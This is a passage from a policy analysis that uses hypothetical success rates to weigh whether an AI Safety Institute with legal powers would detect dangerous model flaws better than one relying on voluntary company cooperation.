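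This result depends on companies being as willing to show dangerous models as safe ones. If companies hide their worst models, the skilled head might see only 40% of those with dangerous flaws. The chance of success would then fall to 24%, the same as for the weak head with powers. If the skilled head saw less than 40%, the weak head would do better. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. AISI could help by publishing how often each company refuses or delays access, though companies might object.

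Powers also last longer than directors. If half of all directors are skilled and half are weak, a body with powers succeeds 50% of the time on average, and one without them 30%. Skilled directors also make more difference when they have powers. In the table, replacing a weak director with a skilled one raises the success rate by 52 percentage points with powers and 36 without. A government that has found an excellent director therefore has a stronger reason to give the body powers.

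Powers might make companies less open. An engineer who would discuss a model's weaknesses with a friendly tester may say nothing to a regulator who can issue fines. Suppose this reduced the skilled team's chance of finding the flaw from 80% to 60%. Overall success would fall from 76% to 57%, which is still better than the 48% without powers. But if the chance of finding the flaw fell below about 50%, overall success would be lower than without powers.

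A narrow power would carry less risk. Parliament could require companies to tell AISI how they trained each leading model and which dangerous material they left out, while keeping the tests voluntary. AISI's researchers would then have the information they now lack, even if its director were a poor negotiator.
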